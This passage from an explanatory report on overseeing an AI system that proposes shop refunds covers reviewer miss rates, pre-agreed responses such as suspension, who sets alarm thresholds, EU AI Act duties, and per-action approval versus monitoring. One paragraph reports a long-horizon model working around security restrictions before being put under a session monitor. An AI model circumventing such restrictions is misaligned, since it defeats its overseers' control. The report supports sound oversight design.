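Errors have become rarer, but in the signal detection model described earlier, that change would raise the miss rate only from about 31% to 46%. The desk still has to look for another reason, such as less time allowed or a larger workload.

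The written policy hasn't changed, but reviewers may be applying it more leniently. Seeded cases can't test this because they contain factual errors, whereas deciding whether to grant an over-limit refund is a matter of judgement. The desk removes the dates from the baseline week's 150 over-limit proposals and asks reviewers to decide them again. They grant 20 of the 50 rejected in the baseline week and reject 5 of the 100 granted then. Some decisions would change in any repeat, but if the standard is the same, about as many should change in each direction. A split as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

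Reviewers would grant 77% of last year's proposals instead of 67%. If the same 10-percentage-point increase applied to this year's 600 over-limit proposals, the looser reading would account for about 60 of the 400 exceptions. The unchanged grant rate had hidden this because the update produced more over-limit proposals, and probably weaker ones.

### Responses agreed in advance

The tests take time, especially the seeded cases, and the desk may lose money while it waits for the results. Without a plan, it will also be tempted to choose whichever response causes the least trouble that week. It can avoid this by agreeing in advance on what will trigger and end each response.

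| Response | Trigger | What the desk does | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sampling | Any chart raises an alarm | Auditors recheck 600 routine approvals a week instead of 200 | The desk has explained the alarm |
| Second review | Reviewers miss more than half of the seeded errors | A second person checks every exception and one in ten ordinary approvals | The miss rate stays below 40% for two months |
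| Withdrawal of standing permissions | More than 10% of the rechecked uses were wrong | Reviewers decide these cases individually again | Someone makes a fresh case for the permission |
| Return to an earlier version | The current version does worse on the same complaints | The vendor restores the earlier version for the affected cases | A corrected version passes the same test |
| Lower volume | Second reviews fall two days behind | The AI system handles 6,000 complaints a week and staff handle the rest | The backlog has gone |
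| Suspension | Payments have no matching record, or confirmed losses exceed $50,000 in a week | The shop pays no refunds that the AI system proposed | The desk has fixed the cause and completed a limited trial |

The thresholds are examples, and an organisation would set its own according to the losses it can bear. It doesn't have to try the milder responses first. Unexplained payments would justify suspension on the first day, but a small rise in approvals would justify only more sampling.

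In the worked example, the alarms lead to more sampling, and the 70% miss rate leads to second review of about 1,330 cases a week, which takes 44 hours at two minutes each. Returning completely to the earlier version would be a mistake because it would bring back the old share of bad ordinary proposals. With reviewers still missing 70% of them, wrong refunds would rise from about 233 to 620 a week. The desk can instead use the earlier version only for complaints about orders above $200 until the vendor corrects the new one. If reviewers are hurried, lower volume would also help, since 6,000 proposals a week would give them two-thirds more time for each.

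A response also has to take effect in the software. Jarmak points out that a review can record a rejection without blocking the rejected action. The desk should therefore rehearse a suspension and check in the ledger that payments stop. It also needs to name the people who can order a suspension. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It says the real evidence is a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened.

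After a suspension, the desk should restore one kind of action at a time. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority this way and not treating good results with one kind of action as evidence about another. A month of correct replacements would therefore not justify letting the agent issue refunds without review.

OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model worked around security restrictions, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company then restored limited access with a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions and can pause a session. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access was restored, although it had tested the new safeguards on only a small set of replayed cases.

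### Who sets the thresholds

A manager whose results depend on how many refunds the desk handles has reasons to want fewer alarms. Each alarm immediately brings extra audits and slower refunds, while the wrong payments it might prevent come to light weeks later, perhaps in another department's budget. Even an honest manager can always make a plausible argument for wider limits, because some alarms are false. Widening the limits on the approval chart from three standard deviations to five would almost eliminate false alarms, but the steady climb from 93% to 97% would cross the upper limit in week 17 instead of week 10. Resetting the baseline after each alarm would hide the climb altogether.

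Attendees at the NIST workshops described the same pressure on a larger scale. Rao and colleagues report remarks about developers who want to "move fast and break things" even in high-consequence fields, and about a lack of incentives to worry about harm to others. One attendee said that building monitoring tools takes support from customers, who otherwise have no incentive to pay for the extra feature. Another asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring given so many compliance failures. These anonymous remarks, taken from notes, show that practitioners worry about the problem, but not how often commercial pressure has weakened a threshold.

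The risk or audit department should therefore set the thresholds and approve any reset of the baseline. The refund manager knows the work better and should be able to propose changes and object in writing, but shouldn't make the decision. Neither should the vendor, since it benefits from heavy use of its product. In a small shop with no separate department, the owner or an outside accountant could take the role.

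An auditor's independence is of little use without the authority to act on problems. Gaube and colleagues describe a layer of compliance oversight above the people who check individual outputs and those who follow aggregate data. In their example, a hospital compliance officer can order a model to be retrained based on patient reports. An auditor at the desk who can only send a monthly report to the refund manager has much less influence. The shop also shouldn't reward auditors for the number of alarms they raise or dismiss.

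### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its main monitoring duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A refund desk's system is probably not high-risk, but a similar system that a bank used to decide on consumer loans probably would be. Four of the Act's articles are relevant here.

- **Article 12** requires systems to allow the automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring the system in operation.
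- **Article 14** requires providers to supply systems in a form that lets human overseers monitor them, detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias, as Mishcon de Reya also sets out.
- **Article 26** applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the full text. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, and monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use.
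- **Article 72** requires providers to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance for as long as the systems exist. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers* notes that some of these data may come from deployers.

The four articles require logging and monitoring in general, but none requires anyone to track approval or exception rates. A deployer might still have to track these rates if the provider's instructions call for it, because Article 26 requires deployers to base their monitoring on those instructions. Banks and other financial institutions can meet this monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

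The Act's treatment of automation bias is similarly general. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers must enable awareness of the bias and that the Act divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider could warn reviewers about automation bias without anyone measuring how many errors the reviewers miss.

The 2026 Omnibus, an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, moved several of the dates. Articles 12, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by EU product legislation. Systems on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

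The postponement covers the rules that define a high-risk system, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect until those rules apply, even though the postponement does not name the chapter containing it. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans. The Commission could use the template to request figures on human review, but the amendment does not require this.

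Rao and colleagues cite continuous monitoring requirements for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). They refer only to monitoring in general and do not indicate that agencies must track approval or exception rates.

### Approving every action or being able to intervene

Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to monitor a system and intervene. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a person from camera images, it also requires two people to separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. People disagree about whether the general rule for AI agents should be the ability to intervene or confirmation before action.

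The best argument for requiring approval of every action is that a reviewer can stop a bad action before it does any harm. Even a reviewer who misses 70% of bad proposals stops the other 30%. Monitoring often detects a problem only after the money has gone or the file has been deleted. Even if a chart detects a sudden change within 1,000 decisions, those decisions have already gone ahead. Universal approval also makes a named person responsible for each action, and it doesn't depend on a risk score, which may be low for a new kind of error.

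People who have to approve hundreds of similar requests may stop reading them. The approval requirement then causes delay and creates a misleading record of human control. Gaube and colleagues warn of this illusion of control in systems that hold people responsible for preventing harm but don't give them the means to do so. Approving actions one at a time also fails to reveal harmful sequences of steps that are each acceptable on their own. Both problems are reasons for monitoring and intervention, which is how Gaube and colleagues define oversight. They judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

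The choice depends partly on how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose 1,000 of the desk's 10,000 weekly proposals are bad. If people review everything, 300 bad refunds get through at a 30% miss rate and 700 at 70%. Now suppose a risk score selects 2,000 proposals for human approval, and 800 of these are bad. If reviewers have more time and miss only 20%, they stop 640, and 360 bad refunds get through. Universal approval is better only if its miss rate is below 36%. If the score selects only 500 of the bad proposals, 600 get through at the same 20% miss rate, and universal approval is better at any miss rate below 60%.

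The other main consideration is whether someone can undo the action. If the desk held ordinary refunds for a day before payment, auditors could cancel a suspicious group of them, so requiring approval for each one would add little. Approval would add more for payments that nobody can recover and for the deletion of customer records. Jarmak recommends a minimum set of actions that always need approval, however well the agent has performed.

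For the desk, the case for mandatory approval is therefore strongest for over-limit refunds and changes to bank details, which are few enough for reviewers to read properly. For small, routine refunds, monitoring with a day's delay before payment is better, if someone watches the figures and can stop the payments during that day.
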